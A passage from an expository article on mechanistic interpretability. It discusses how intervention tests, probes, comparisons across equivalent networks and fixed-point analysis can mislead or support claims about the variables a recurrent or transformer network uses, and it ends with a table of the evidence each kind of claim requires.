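But the incorrect description of that network also passed an intervention test. The nonlinear map changed s as well as m, so the test doesn't show that m had any effect. We can detect this problem by comparing the whole hidden state before and after the intervention. This is easy when the relevant variables are single units and harder when they are spread over many units.

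Testing the map on new inputs can expose some false alignments. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the learned nonlinear maps no longer matched the algorithm well. But the map in the parity example works for every binary sequence, so generalization alone is not enough to show that a description is correct.

An intervention can also fail for reasons unrelated to the variable. Copying one coordinate of the circle network can produce the state (0, 0), which no input sequence reaches. The unusual result shows that one coordinate cannot carry parity by itself, but not how the network would respond in any state that an input sequence can reach.

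### Looking for descriptions that equivalent networks share

A third reply is to keep only the features that all equivalent networks share. The original sign network computes parity without m, so storing the first input is not necessary for parity. Proving that a feature is unnecessary takes only one counterexample, with no probe or intervention. This conclusion does not contradict the probe's result, since the extended network does store its first input.

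Where the theory is known, we can sometimes state exactly which features are shared by networks with the same input-output function. Examples are the minimal automaton for a function of discrete inputs and the Markov parameters for a linear network. We usually lack such a description for trained networks whose input-output functions agree only approximately.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares two networks without first describing either one's algorithm. It calls two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method creates variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behavior on the task. It then measures how well the hidden activity of one network linearly predicts that of another, in both directions. The resulting score is close to 1 if each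 network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if each is always closer to its own variants.

One test of the method used transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It compared six algorithms written for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so the scores reflect more than differences in performance.

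The result for the parity example depends on how the method creates variants. If it can create variants of the extended network without m, comparing them with the original sign network could show that both networks track parity in the same way. If every variant keeps m, the extended network is closer to its own variants than to the original network, and the method wrongly classifies the two networks as having different algorithms. So researchers first have to know which components are irrelevant, which again requires interventions. For the sentence-completion task, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier studies of the models.

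The definition also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva note that allowing all possible maps brings back the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, because almost any network can then implement almost any algorithm.

### Accepting several descriptions

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any description that lets them do so reliably. Similarly, explanatory pluralists in the philosophy of science accept several explanations of one phenomenon when those explanations answer different questions or simplify the phenomenon differently.

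In the parity example, "m stores the first input" and "s tracks parity" are both true. The first predicts what the probe will read, and the second predicts the outputs. The incorrect description also predicts the outputs, even after interventions that use the nonlinear map, so we would have to accept it too if prediction under those interventions were the only standard. But a researcher who tried to control the network by changing only m would find that this does not change the outputs. Accepting several descriptions therefore works best when each one specifies which changes to the actual hidden state it covers.

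### What common claims need as evidence

A variable can be decodable from one part of the hidden state while the network uses a copy in another part. Suppose units 1 and 2 always have the same value, but only unit 1 affects the output. A linear probe could read the variable from unit 2 alone with perfect accuracy. Changing unit 2 would not affect the output, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not use the variable. Testing whether the network uses a particular direction in the hidden state therefore requires an intervention along that direction, and showing that it does not use a variable also requires a search for other copies.

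A hidden state can stay in one region for a long time without being near a stable fixed point, so claims about fixed points need a different kind of evidence. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*) trained rectified linear recurrent networks, with random noise as input, to imitate processes that switch at random between discrete states, each with its own output probabilities. The networks' hidden states lingered in separate regions that favored different outputs, but this alone does not show that each region contained a stable fixed point.

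When Torre and colleagues removed the noise, however, the hidden states converged to a single fixed point from every starting state they tried. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed orbit, slowly through some regions and quickly between them. Interventions on the networks confirmed that a small group of units triggered the fast transitions. Analyzing only the fixed point would have missed most of this behavior. Clusters of hidden states are therefore not enough to show that a network holds each value at its own fixed point.

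The table lists evidence for four common claims about a single network, and what we would need to extend each claim to other networks.

| Claim about a variable | Evidence in one network | Evidence needed for other networks |
|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | A probe predicts it on new sequences, and does better than the same probe on an untrained network | A proof that histories with different values need different hidden states, or probes on many trained networks; even the proof does not guarantee that a simple probe will work |
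| The network uses it | Replacing its value changes the outputs as predicted, on new inputs too, without directly changing other variables | A proof that the function requires it, or interventions on many trained networks |
| It lies along a direction | Changing the hidden state along that direction has the predicted effect, and changing it along other directions does not | A comparison that allows for signed permutations in tanh networks or a change of basis in linear ones |
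| The network holds it at a fixed point | With the input that is present while the network holds the value, the hidden state returns after a small displacement, and moving it to another fixed point changes the later output | An analysis of fixed points in each network, since matching outputs on a task do not guarantee matching fixed points |
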